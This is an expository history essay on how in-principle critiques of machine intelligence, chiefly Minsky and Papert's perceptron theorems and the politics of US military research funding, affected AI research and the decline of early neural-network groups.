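# How In-Principle Critiques of Machine Intelligence Shaped AI Funding and Research

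## What an in-principle critique is, and who paid for AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that tries to build machines able to use language, learn, reason and solve problems. The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. Almost since then, some philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists have argued that the field, or a large branch of it, cannot succeed. Their best-known arguments include a set of theorems about an early kind of neural network and a skeptical report that the mathematician James Lighthill wrote for Britain's main science funder in 1973. They also include the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's case that human skill is not a matter of following rules, and several attempts to use Kurt Gödel's results in logic to show that no computer program could match a human mathematician. Popular histories credit some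 of these arguments with cutting off the field's funding.

Whether in-principle critiques shaped AI funding and research is a question about both logic and budgets. It also matters for AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm and includes making them do what people intend and testing whether they do. A funder who believes that machines can never become very capable has little reason to pay for most of that work.

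### What counts as in principle

John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon, who proposed the Dartmouth workshop, conjectured that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. In-principle critics deny this. The passage appears in the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of US government support for computing.

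An in-principle critique contradicts some part of that conjecture by arguing that a machine, or a kind of machine, cannot acquire some ability however much time, money or hardware it gets. A pessimistic argument is not an in-principle one if a faster computer or another decade of work would remove the obstacle it describes.

Because the conjecture covers every feature of intelligence, a critic can refute it with a single exception. But that exception may not matter to any funder. A machine that could never do some particular thing might still translate documents, fly aircraft or discover drugs, so refuting the conjecture need not weaken the case for funding.

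People often confuse in-principle critiques with weaker claims, such as the claim that progress is slow. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be able to take over any human function in an organization. By 1985 he had clearly been wrong about the date, but that is no evidence that the goal is unreachable.

Another is the judgment that some work isn't worth its cost to the people paying for it. In 1970 the US Navy dropped a project on preventing tooth decay through diet, after 14 years of support, for a reason that didn't depend on whether the diet would work. According to *Implementation Of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), the Navy reasoned that most sailors did not serve long enough for the research to bear directly on its needs.

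The claim that one method will fail is harder to separate from an in-principle critique, since the definition above allows for critiques of a *kind* of machine. Usually such a claim is a forecast from the method's record so far. Sometimes it is a proof that no budget could make the method work, which is an in-principle critique of that method only. Readers go wrong when they apply it to the goal as well. This mistake was easy to make in the 1970s because of results in complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that researchers found many of AI's central problems were "NP-complete", or worse. This meant that every general method then known could take exponentially longer as the problem grew. The finding dashed hopes of one ingenious breakthrough, but researchers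 carried on by writing programs that handled many cases well and others badly.

Real documents tend to mix these claims, and an official with a fixed budget may not much care which one a critic is making, because impossible work and slow work can look equally easy to cut. The difference matters later, when someone asks whether the critic was right.

### Two approaches competing for the same money

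Early researchers split over how to build an intelligent machine. One approach, symbolic AI, used programmed rules to manipulate explicit symbols. Its first well-known program was the Logic Theorist, which Simon, Allen Newell and the programmer J. C. Shaw had running by the summer of 1956. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's book on the logical foundations of mathematics. The program stored formulas as lists of symbols. Its programmers wrote both the logical rules it used to transform them and the heuristics (efficient but fallible rules of thumb) it used to decide which steps to try.

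Neural-network research, or connectionism, tries to build intelligence from many simple connected units whose connection strengths are learned from examples. The leading early example was the perceptron, developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. In its simplest form, it has a set of fixed detectors, each of which responds to some feature of an image. The machine multiplies each response by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "yes" if the total passes a threshold. When the answer is wrong, a training procedure adjusts the weights, so the machine can learn to tell one shape from another without anyone writing a rule for it.

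The two camps shared patrons. The US Navy funded Rosenblatt's laboratory, and the Office of Naval Research supported Minsky's early work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Minsky, later the best-known critic of perceptrons, had himself written a doctoral dissertation on neural nets in 1954. The symbolic camp won more prestige. Four of the first ten recipients of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, were AI researchers (Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon), and Haigh notes that all four favored the symbolic approach. Because the camps had overlapping funders and researchers, a critique of one approach could move money to the other without changing total AI funding.

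### A handful of patrons

AI began with a small private grant. McCarthy proposed the Dartmouth workshop to the Rockefeller Foundation. Two of its officers, Warren Weaver and Robert Morison, were doubtful, and Morison pressed for a wider list of participants. In 1955 the foundation agreed to give $7,500, mostly for the academics' summer salaries and expenses. Companies paid for their own staff. IBM was enthusiastic at first, but its interest cooled, and an internal report from about 1960 recommended strongly against broad support for AI.

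The military was already paying for much of the rest. The Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist through its think tank, the RAND Corporation. At MIT, McCarthy and Minsky started their AI project on a spoken agreement with the head of a military-funded electronics laboratory. He gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch", and in return they supervised some graduate students.

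The scale of funding changed in 1962, when the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), a research arm of the US Defense Department, opened an office for computing. Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, regarded AI as a key to better military command and control. Project MAC, an ARPA-funded computing project at MIT, spent roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. That was about $770,000 a year, or roughly a hundred times the Dartmouth grant. McCarthy's new laboratory at Stanford and the group at Carnegie Tech (later Carnegie Mellon) became the other main centers. Newell, quoted by the National Research Council, later recalled that support of this kind "had not been in our wildest imaginings".

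ARPA awarded this money without formal competitive review and without requiring specific results. Licklider had taught at MIT before joining ARPA, returned to MIT to run Project MAC, and then went back to ARPA for a second term. Haigh concedes in Communications of the ACM that this looks too cozy by modern standards, but points out that the same system also produced computer graphics, time-sharing and the internet. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, most of it at MIT and Stanford.

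The funding system was generous but fragile. AI research needed large, expensive computers, so a laboratory that lost its sponsor could not carry on with pencil and paper. Other sponsors were hard to find because the field had produced little that a company would want to sell. Civilian government funding was also scarce, since the National Science Foundation (NSF) made few grants for computing research in the 1950s and 1960s. Researchers therefore had to keep persuading a few officials that spectacular success was close, and they made promises that critics could later hold against them.

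This arrangement could both help and hinder a critic. There were no referees for a skeptical book or report to persuade, and an official who trusted the researchers could ignore it. But if it persuaded that official, or the official's superiors, there was no panel of independent scientists to oppose a cut. Insiders' histories of AI closely follow the swings in government money. They call the low points "AI winters", periods in which funding for AI and confidence in it are supposed to have collapsed. Historians agree that a winter began in the late 1980s but dispute the one often placed in the 1970s.

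### What Congress restricted, and when

In 1969, while the Vietnam War was turning many Americans against military influence on universities, Congress limited what the Defense Department could fund. Senator Mike Mansfield, as quoted in Physics Today in 1970, objected to the balance of support. The department was set to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, compared with $277 million from the NSF, and Mansfield thought academic scientists should not depend on the military that much. His objection did not concern AI or the quality of the research.

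The Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of that year's defense authorization act, barred the department from spending fiscal 1970 funds on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Its direct effect was small, although AI histories often treat it as a turning point. The GAO audit found that the department had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. This affected $8.8 million in fiscal 1970 funds, about 2 percent of the money available for basic research, but the auditors warned that the figure understated the long-run loss because many of the projects would otherwise have been funded for years.

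ARPA disqualified none of its 403 research projects. It read the law more broadly than the Army, Navy and Air Force did, requiring only that each project have at least one military application. The auditors doubted some of its decisions, including its approval of a $9.6 million project to build computer tools for behavioral scientists. Officials in the military services told the auditors that almost any project could be made to look relevant with the right phrases. ARPA's director instead told Congress that the agency had already reviewed its work in late 1967 and early 1968 and turned it toward defense, so the law mainly forced it to put the military purpose of every project in writing.

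That account fits what happened to AI. Lawrence Roberts became director of ARPA's computing office in 1969. He gave AI a formal program with its own budget line, which exposed it to more scrutiny. The National Research Council concluded that the money going to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "even diminish much", but that ARPA wanted more interim reports and tangible results. The Council also blames the amendment for a swift decline in some military support for basic research. Caution among officials may explain part of the gap between that judgment and the 2 percent figure. *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203*, published in Physics Today in 1970, reports that the Pentagon went beyond the letter of the law by applying the test to money left over from earlier years. Ordinary budget cuts probably explain more of it. President Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, told Physics Today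 that defense spending on university research had fallen by roughly $20 million in a year, and that the amendment accounted for perhaps $5 million of that.

The strict test lasted one fiscal year. In October 1970 Congress replaced it with *Public Law 91-441*, which required only a "potential relationship" to a military function and let the Secretary of Defense decide what qualified. The same act stated Congress's view that the NSF should provide a larger share of support for basic science. According to Physics Today's *Prospects for physics support continue to deteriorate*, Mansfield thought the new wording was worse than no amendment because it returned the decision to the department. The U.S. Code still contains a loose test of this kind.

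Many accounts of AI's history nevertheless date the decisive law to 1973. Haigh's column, for example, says that Congress forbade ARPA that year to fund work not directly related to military needs. That description matches the wording of the 1969 Mansfield Amendment. The research title of the main defense authorization act of 1973, U.S. Congress' *Public Law 93-155* (1973), sets spending limits for each service but does not require research to be relevant to military needs. Another measure that year may have added a restriction, but these accounts seem more likely to have misdated the Mansfield Amendment than to describe a second, tougher law.

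The law dates from 1969, so the pressure on military-funded science was well under way before Lighthill wrote his 1973 report. Dating the law to 1973 makes the two seem to have hit AI together. The pressure also affected far more research than section 203 disqualified. In *Retreating from Science*, Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026) found that political pressures drove Defense Department funding of university research down by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s, and that it never fully recovered.

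### Four questions

This background makes it easy to give a critic too much credit. If a laboratory loses funding two years after someone publishes an argument against AI, the argument can seem to have caused the loss. Four questions help to test such an explanation in every case from the perceptron theorems to the present.

What a critic argued is different from what the argument established. The argument is often narrower than people remember, and a theorem can be correct and still have little bearing on the machines that people go on to build.

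The third question is how the argument reached whoever controlled the money. A funder may have commissioned it, an adviser may have passed it on, or it may have worked slowly, by discouraging students from entering a field. This is often the hardest question. The National Research Council observed in 1999 that few histories of AI had used funding agencies' files, and that its own account rested mainly on published work and interviews. Researchers' memories are better evidence of what they believed about a cut than of why an official made it.

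The fourth is what would probably have happened without the critique. For American universities in the early 1970s, the figure from Gross and colleagues gives a rough baseline. An AI laboratory that lost a third of its defense money in those years would have done better than university science as a whole, so the wider decline in funding would be enough to explain its loss.

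## What Minsky and Papert proved about perceptrons

The case against the perceptron is the easiest of the classic critiques to check, because most of it is mathematics. Minsky made it with Seymour Papert, a mathematician and colleague at MIT. Minsky and Papert proved the central results in a conference paper, *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (1967), and developed them into a book, *Perceptrons* (1969). Many histories blame the book for the loss of funding for neural-network research. Its main theorems have held up, but they cover a much smaller class of machines than the book's reputation suggests.

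### How a perceptron decides and learns

A perceptron works on a picture made of small squares, or points, each either black (1) or white (0). Each of its fixed detectors depends on certain points and outputs 1 if they pass some test, such as "these two points are both black", and 0 if they fail it. If the detector outputs are φ₁, φ₂ and so on, their weights are α₁, α₂ and so on, and the threshold is θ, then the machine answers "yes" exactly when

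α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … > θ.

Learning changes only the weights and the threshold, and only after a mistake. If the machine wrongly outputs "no", the training procedure adds 1 to the weight of every detector that output 1 and lowers the threshold by 1, which makes a "yes" more likely next time. After a wrong "yes", it does the reverse.

The main result about this procedure is the perceptron convergence theorem. Suppose some setting of the weights and threshold would classify every picture in a finite set correctly. If the trainer keeps cycling through the set, the procedure will reach such a setting after a finite number of corrections, even though the trainer doesn't know one in advance.

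The theorem doesn't establish which properties have such a setting. Minsky and Papert found nothing on that question in the large perceptron literature. They also thought the guarantee was weaker than it sounds. A real machine stores its weights to limited precision, so it has a finite number of settings, and trying them all would also find the right one eventually. They therefore wanted to know how much faster the perceptron learns than blind search.

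### Exclusive-or

The best-known failure involves just two inputs. Exclusive-or is the property that exactly one of them is 1. Suppose a single threshold unit receives the two inputs directly, with weights α and β. To compute exclusive-or it has to satisfy four inequalities:

- When neither input is 1, the answer must be "no", so 0 ≤ θ.
- When only the first is 1, the answer must be "yes", so α > θ.
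- When only the second is 1, the answer must be "yes", so β > θ.
- When both are 1, the answer must be "no", so α + β ≤ θ.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives α + β > 2θ. The first requires that θ not be negative, so 2θ is at least θ, and therefore α + β > θ. This contradicts the fourth, so no weights work, however long the training lasts.

The exclusive-or limit applies only to a single unit wired directly to its inputs, and it is not the book's main finding, though popular accounts often present it that way. A perceptron can compute exclusive-or if it has one more detector, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. With a weight of −2 on that detector and 1 on each input, the weighted sum exceeds a threshold of 0 only when exactly one input is 1. Minsky and Papert were interested in large pictures, where a detector that combines two points may not be enough.

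### Order, and why parity is the worst case

Minsky and Papert defined the order of a property as the smallest number k for which some perceptron computes the property using only detectors that each depend on at most k points. The definition puts no limit on how many detectors the perceptron has. Exclusive-or has order 2.

Some properties that look hard have low order. A figure is convex if it has no dents or holes, which can be tested by looking for two black points with a white point midway between them. This test needs only one detector for each pair of points, and each detector depends on just the pair and its midpoint, so convexity has order at most 3. Checking whether a picture has an exact number of black points, such as 50, requires only order 2. Papert (1988) recalled in *One AI or Many?* that more than half of the book was about what perceptrons can do.

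Parity is the property that the number of black points is odd. For two points, it is the same as exclusive-or. For n points, it has order n, which means that at least one detector must depend on all n points. That defeats the purpose of the design, which was to reach a global judgment by adding up local evidence.

The proof relies on symmetry. Any detector that depends on k points is equivalent to a weighted sum of masks, which are simpler detectors that each output 1 when every point in a particular set of at most k points is black, so it is enough to consider masks. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so shuffling the points never changes the right answer. If one set of weights works, the shuffled versions of it work too, and so does their average, which gives all masks of the same size the same weight.

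That turns the problem into one about polynomials. If m points are black, the number of masks of size j that output 1 is the number of ways of choosing j points from m, which is a polynomial in m of degree j. The weighted sum is therefore a polynomial in m of degree at most k. To compute parity, it has to be below the threshold at m = 0, above it at m = 1, below it at m = 2, and so on up to m = n. A polynomial that crosses a level n times has degree at least n, so k must be at least n.

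A perceptron with a large enough detector can still compute parity, but if its detectors are masks, the weights become enormous. For three inputs, parity is

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) + 4x₁x₂x₃,

where each product is a mask. The total is 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise:

| Inputs equal to 1 | Single inputs | Pairs | All three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
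| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 4 | 1 |

Choosing different weights cannot bring the largest one below 4. To see why, take the machine's weighted sum for each of the eight possible pictures, add the sums for the pictures with an odd number of black points, and subtract the sums for the rest. A mask that ignores some point contributes nothing to this total, because changing that point's color leaves the mask's output the same but switches whether it is added or subtracted. Only the weight of the mask covering all three points is left. If the machine's sum is at least 1 on each of the four odd pictures and at most 0 on the others, the total, and hence that weight, is at least 4.

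With n points there are 2^(n−1) odd pictures, so by the same argument the largest weight must be at least 2^(n−1) in size. (It is negative when n is even.) This bound is 512 for 10 points and 524,288 for 20. For a picture of 20 by 20 points, it has 121 digits.

This makes learning impractical as well as storage. The mask that covers every point outputs 1 only for the all-black picture, so its weight changes only when the trainer corrects the machine on that picture, by 1 each time. If the weight starts at zero, it would need at least 2^(n−1) of these corrections. The convergence theorem still holds, but the number of corrections, though finite, is too large to be useful. Minsky and Papert also calculated that storing the weights in a uniform format would take about twice as much memory as storing a list of every picture with an even number of black points.

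### Connectedness

Connectedness is a more natural test than parity for a machine meant to recognize shapes. A figure is connected if one can get from any black square to any other by moving between black squares that share an edge. Minsky and Papert proved that the order of connectedness grows without limit as the picture gets larger, so no fixed size of detector is enough for pictures of every size.

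Their proof uses a family of pictures made of an odd number of rows. The odd-numbered rows are completely black, and the rows between them may contain any number of black squares. The figure is connected exactly when each in-between row has at least one black square to bridge the rows above and below it. Rearranging the squares within an in-between row does not affect connectedness, so the symmetry argument again reduces the perceptron to a polynomial, this time in the numbers of black squares in each of these rows. Minsky and Papert then picked a sequence of pictures in which every second one has an empty row, so the pictures alternate between connected and disconnected. The polynomial therefore has to cross the threshold repeatedly along the sequence, and its degree must increase with the number of rows.

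In the 1967 paper, this gives an order of at least roughly the cube root of the number of squares, and a note added before publication raised that lower bound to the square root. The required order is higher still for a picture whose opposite edges join. According to Minsky and Papert, a perceptron needs detectors that each depend on many hundreds of points for a 100-by-100 picture of that kind.

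A separate theorem shows that a perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is connected if each detector depends only on points within a small region, however many points that includes. The proof needs only four long figures whose ends are too far apart for any detector to cover both. The first figure is disconnected. Changing its left end in a certain way makes it connected, and so does changing its right end, but making both changes leaves it disconnected. The perceptron classifies the two connected figures correctly only if each change on its own raises the sum above the threshold. Since no detector depends on both ends, making both changes raises the sum by the two amounts together, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the fourth figure as connected. This is the same contradiction as in the exclusive-or case, with the two ends of the figure as the inputs.

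These theorems show that any such perceptron gets at least one figure wrong, but a machine that fails on contrived patterns of stripes might still do well on most pictures anyone cares about. David Block, a Cornell mathematician who worked with Rosenblatt, made a related objection in a 1970 review. He pointed out that people can't tell at a glance whether a large number of dots is odd or even, and can't easily see which of the two spirals on the book's cover is connected. So a model of human perception should arguably fail at these tasks too. I think this defends perceptrons well as models of the eye but less well as general-purpose learning machines, because people can still solve both problems by counting the dots or tracing the line with a finger.

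An ordinary computer can also compute parity and test connectedness, so the theorems were not an argument that machines in general cannot recognize these patterns. To find the parity of a picture, a program goes through the points one at a time and stores only whether the count so far is odd or even. Minsky and Papert also described a program that tests connectedness by following the edges of the figure. It stores only two positions in the picture, which takes about 27 bits of working memory for a picture of 100 by 100 squares. They suspected that connectedness is inherently serial, meaning that a machine cannot do all the steps at once.

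### The conjecture about more layers

The proofs depend on the perceptron having a single layer of learned weights between its detectors and its answer. Adding a layer of threshold units in between, called a hidden layer, changes the result for parity. A machine with n hidden units, each connected to every point, can compute it. The first unit turns on when at least one point is black, the second when at least two are, and so on. Their output weights alternate between +1 and −1, starting with +1, and the output's threshold is 0. If three points are black, the first three units are on and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, so the answer is "yes". If four are black, the sum is 0 and the answer is "no". On the 20-by-20 picture, 400 hidden units with output weights of 1 or −1 replace the 121-digit weight and a similarly large number of masks.

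Minsky and Papert knew this, and their 1967 paper includes the construction in a discussion of two-layer machines that the physicist Augusto Gamba had built. The same design also gets around another of their theorems, which says that two properties of order 1 can have a combination of arbitrarily high order. Their proof of that theorem needed a repair, which Bruce and Easdown supplied in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons* (2009). Minsky and Papert were "quite certain" that it was misleading to conclude that a second layer removes the perceptron's limits in general. They expected two-layer machines to do well on printed characters but badly on connectedness and symmetry, and they conjectured that connectedness would need an impractical number of hidden units.

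Minsky and Papert had no proof of this. A hidden unit may depend on every point, so order no longer restricts anything, and they had found no way to extend the averaging argument to the inner weights. They admitted in the same paper that they did not understand these machines very well. In the last chapter of the 1969 book, they described the view that adding layers would be "sterile" as an "intuitive judgement" and called testing it an important research problem.

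Their conjecture about two layers also has little bearing on deeper networks, which can carry out the steps of a serial program in successive layers. To test connectedness, the first layers can mark one black square, and each later layer can mark any black squares next to those already marked. After enough layers, the figure is connected if every black square is marked. Threshold units can carry out every step, and most of them need only a few nearby inputs. A long spiral requires a large number of layers.

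The book contains a valid in-principle critique of one kind of machine and a forecast about a broader kind. The theorems could make the forecast seem better supported than it was, and present-day theorems against machine intelligence raise the same problem. Papert later conceded much of this, writing that readers took the book as proof that the neural-network approach was dead, when it had demonstrated "something much less than this". He also called the book misleading for suggesting that one-layer networks were central to the approach.

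### The missing training method

In 1969, researchers lacked a good way to train hidden layers. The perceptron rule works because the trainer knows what the output unit should have produced. The trainer has no such target for a hidden unit, so when the network makes a mistake, it is unclear which hidden weights to change. Changing each weight slightly to see the effect doesn't help much either, because a threshold unit is either on or off, and a small change in a weight usually leaves its output the same.

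Backpropagation solves both problems. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that every small change in a weight slightly changes the network's output. The network processes an example, and the procedure measures the error in its answer. For each output unit, the procedure calculates how much the error would change if that unit's total input rose slightly. It passes these numbers backward, multiplying each by the weight of the connection it travels along. Each hidden unit adds up the numbers that reach it and multiplies the total by the slope of its own curve. The result is how much the error would change if the hidden unit's total input rose slightly. The procedure then adjusts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

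Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to calculate how to adjust every weight in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as running the network. Paul Werbos described its use for neural networks in his 1974 doctoral thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986.

One early demonstration was a small network that learned exclusive-or. Papert noted that it took 2,232 training steps. At each step the network saw one of the four possible pairs of inputs, so it saw each pair 558 times on average. Papert thought the result could be read favorably or unfavorably. The network had learned something that no one-layer machine could, but it had done so very slowly, and nobody had a theory of which tasks would be slower still.

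### The objections of 1988

Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new chapter on the revival of neural network research. They argued that backpropagation was a form of hill-climbing, which repeatedly makes whichever small change most improves the current result, and that hill-climbing tends to work on small problems and fail on large ones. Unlike their earlier results about perceptrons, this argument was not a theorem.

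One worry was that training would get stuck in local minima, which are settings of the weights where every small change increases the error even though a much better setting exists elsewhere. This sometimes happens in small networks, but in large ones local minima have turned out to be a much smaller obstacle than people feared. A network with millions of weights can move in millions of directions, and it is rare for all of them to increase the error. Large networks also have many different good settings, so training doesn't need to find a particular one. Theorists can prove this only for simplified cases, but experience with training large networks clearly supports it.

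Minsky and Papert also worried about sampling noise. The early demonstrations could measure the error on every possible input before adjusting the weights. That is impossible on a realistic problem, so the procedure has to estimate the right adjustment from a sample, and they doubted that it would find a solution if the estimates were poor. Nearly all large networks now learn this way, from small random batches of examples, and the errors in the estimates mostly average out over many small steps. The objection holds only where the useful signal is very weak, as it is for parity.

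Their broadest claim was that performance would collapse as problems grew. Papert summarized the new chapter as suggesting that the revival's theories "might be built on quicksand", because they rested on toy-sized problems, and added that networks "scale very badly". This forecast was badly wrong. Networks with hundreds of billions of weights, trained by backpropagation, now write software and prove new theorems, and over a wide range their errors have fallen smoothly as developers added weights, data and computing power. Papert had a stronger case in saying that no theoretical analysis showed that networks would keep working at a realistic size. Researchers learned that they would mainly by building larger ones, and the theory is still incomplete.

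He also argued that the demonstrations of the 1980s could easily have run on the computers of 1970, and concluded that better hardware did not explain the revival. He may well be right about the demonstrations, but the results that eventually settled the argument needed vastly more computing power than anyone had in either decade.

### What is left of the argument

Bottou's *Foreword* (2017) to a later reissue of the book suggests asking what Minsky and Papert understood that the researchers of the 1960s and 1980s were missing, and that deep learning is probably missing too. This is a better question than whether they killed perceptron research. Parity gives part of an answer, because networks can easily represent it but it is still hard for them to learn.

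Suppose each example is a string of 100 random bits, and the label is the parity of 10 of those bits, whose positions the learner doesn't know. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 positions from 100. A learner that has found nine of the ten still predicts no better than chance, because the parity of those nine bits matches the label exactly half the time. Backpropagation works by following small improvements, and here there are almost none. The sampling noise that Minsky and Papert warned about hides the little signal there is.

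The examples contain plenty of information. If the labels have no errors, each example is a linear equation in arithmetic modulo 2 (where 1 + 1 = 0), and a standard algebraic method can solve a little over 100 such equations almost instantly. So the difficulty comes from the training method, and neither a larger network nor more examples of the same kind removes it without much more computation.

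Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have a further problem with parity. Flipping any one of the relevant bits changes the answer, so the output must be extremely sensitive to the input. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) that transformers with this much sensitivity occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. Small errors in the weights ruin the computation, so training tends to settle on less sensitive functions. Minsky and Papert had shown something similar in 1967, that a perceptron could compute parity only with impractically precise weights.

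Minsky and Papert would also have recognized the way around this difficulty. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2025), Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki studied a one-layer transformer learning the parity of a hidden set of bits. They proved that any method using gradients of limited precision needs many steps to train on final answers alone. If the training also supplies the correct intermediate results, such as the parity of two bits and then of four, the same network can learn the task in a single update. Writing out intermediate results lets the network work serially, as the 1967 program did when it went through the points one at a time, keeping track of a single bit.

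## How neural-network research lost its money and people

Two of the three main American neural-network groups seem to have turned to other work by about 1966, before Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The book is known for showing that a perceptron cannot compute exclusive-or, but that limit was in print by 1961. In the popular account, funders gave up on neural networks after Minsky and Papert showed this limit. According to *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2022), the field lost nearly a decade of research funding as a result.

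Much of the evidence comes from the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who in 1989 interviewed many of the people involved. His *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) follows three groups: Rosenblatt's, Bernard Widrow's at Stanford University, and one at the nearby Stanford Research Institute (SRI). All three had serious technical trouble well before *Perceptrons* came out.

### Press claims and known problems

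Rosenblatt began his work at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, with money from the Office of Naval Research. In July 1958 he and Marshall Yovits, the Navy official responsible for its funding, presented the project to the press in Washington. Nobody had built a perceptron yet, so Rosenblatt simulated one on an IBM computer. Given squares on the left or right of a field, it identified the correct side in 97 of 100 trials. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine's successors to walk, talk, reproduce themselves and be conscious of their existence.

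The demonstration fell far short of that. A perceptron grouped figures by how much they overlapped on its grid of light sensors, which is enough to tell figures on the left from figures on the right. Olazaran notes that it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared at random positions.

Yovits later defended the publicity, saying that a government office has to show the public what it is paying for if it wants continued support. Rosenblatt complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

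Rosenblatt's technical writing was much more careful than the exaggerations that many accounts blame for the backlash. His 1962 book, *Principles of Neurodynamics*, lists fifteen open problems, including how to train the connections before the last layer. The two he found most baffling were separating a figure from its background and recognizing abstract relations, such as one object being inside another. The first is close to the problem of connectedness, which Minsky and Papert later made a central topic of their book.

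Critics had published similar points. Minsky wrote in an engineering journal in 1961 that networks of this kind could probably never learn to recognize figures made of two separate parts. In the same volume, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to illustrate the limits of a single layer, which he called "extremely severe". Hawkins thought that adding layers was the most attractive solution, but reported that nobody had found a general way to train them.

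None of this ended the funding immediately. The US Army had been funding SRI's neural-network project since 1960 and gave the group a second contract in June 1963, after all these limits had been published. Sponsors could evidently accept the limits as long as they expected the researchers to overcome them.

### Why Widrow and SRI moved on

Widrow, an electrical engineer, built networks from units he called adalines, short for "adaptive linear neuron". In 1960 he and his student Marcian Hoff devised a training rule that, unlike Rosenblatt's, made larger corrections for larger errors. The group's biggest machine of the early 1960s had 1,000 adjustable weights, but only one of its layers could learn.

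Widrow's group worked hard on training two layers. In 1962 Widrow reported some success with a network of just four units. The group's method changed as few units as possible in the first layer, and adjusted the second layer only if that failed. It worked in some experiments, but there was no guarantee that it would work on a new problem, and the group never found a general rule. Widrow told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded", and that this was the main reason they gave up neural networks.

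Meanwhile, the same training rule was working very well elsewhere. It could adjust an antenna to filter out a jamming signal, and engineers at Bell Laboratories used adaptive filters to correct distortion and cancel echoes on telephone lines. Widrow's group also changed the meaning of "adaline" to "adaptive linear element" because neurons had gone out of fashion. Nothing in Widrow's account suggests that a sponsor forced the move.

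SRI's story is less clear-cut. Its project began after Rosenblatt visited in about 1959, looking for engineers who could build cheap adjustable weights. In his machine, each weight was a motor-driven dial, and 512 of them filled a room. The Navy funded a small initial effort at SRI, and the Army then funded the main work until January 1966. SRI's machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights, more than any other neural-network machine of the period.

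Minos's results were not encouraging. In one test it had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 types. When a broken projector ended the test after 75 passes through the slides, Minos was still getting about five wrong, even though these were the slides it had trained on.

Nils Nilsson, the group's main theorist, wrote in 1965 that no efficient procedure existed for training every layer of such a machine. Charles Rosen, who had raised the project's money, told Olazaran that this problem was "most critical" and that everybody knew about it. But Rosen also said the money was running out, and Nilsson recalled that the group had become more interested in symbolic AI. A 1963 program by Larry Roberts, who later headed ARPA's computing office, had impressed them by turning photographs of blocks into line drawings. In 1966 SRI started work on Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic descriptions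 of rooms and blocks to plan its movements. To help, the group hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, who taught them the programming language LISP.

So failure to train several layers was probably the main reason for Widrow's move and one of several for SRI's. But these interviews took place in 1989, when backpropagation had recently made training several layers the field's most celebrated achievement, and hindsight may have made the obstacle seem more decisive than it felt at the time. The publications of 1961, 1962 and 1965 confirm that researchers knew about the problem, but they don't show that it made anyone leave.

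Memories of dates are even less reliable. Widrow said the group changed direction around the time Hoff left to join Intel, in "about 1965 or 1966", but Intel did not exist until 1968. The group probably did change direction in the mid-1960s, since it published its antenna work in 1967.

Olazaran thinks that Minsky, who had consulted at SRI a couple of times, probably helped bring about the change there, although none of the SRI researchers Olazaran quotes gives this as the reason. There is better evidence that hostility to neural networks had reached ARPA. Rosen recalled that selling the robot project to the agency took one and a half to two years, partly because some of the people he had to persuade disliked perceptrons. ARPA eventually paid, but for a project based on the rival approach.

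### Rosenblatt's shrinking budget

Rosenblatt moved to Cornell University in 1959 and worked on perceptrons for the rest of his life. His last perceptron, Tobermory, was supposed to see, hear and speak. He also studied whether memories could be transferred between rats and how to detect planets around other stars.

Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the Office of Naval Research from the mid-1950s to the early 1980s, told Olazaran that the office had funds of around $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or millions. Project MAC's yearly AI budget at MIT would have covered at least fifteen grants of the Navy's size. Denicoff said that Rosenblatt never got money from ARPA or the NSF, mainly because he did not offer a large practical payoff. He also said he knew "for a fact" that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

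Yovits doubted that more money would have helped. He thought a large machine would have been pointless with the components then available. He also recalled that Rosenblatt could not get a security clearance because of his involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War. This probably made it harder for Rosenblatt to get military funding.

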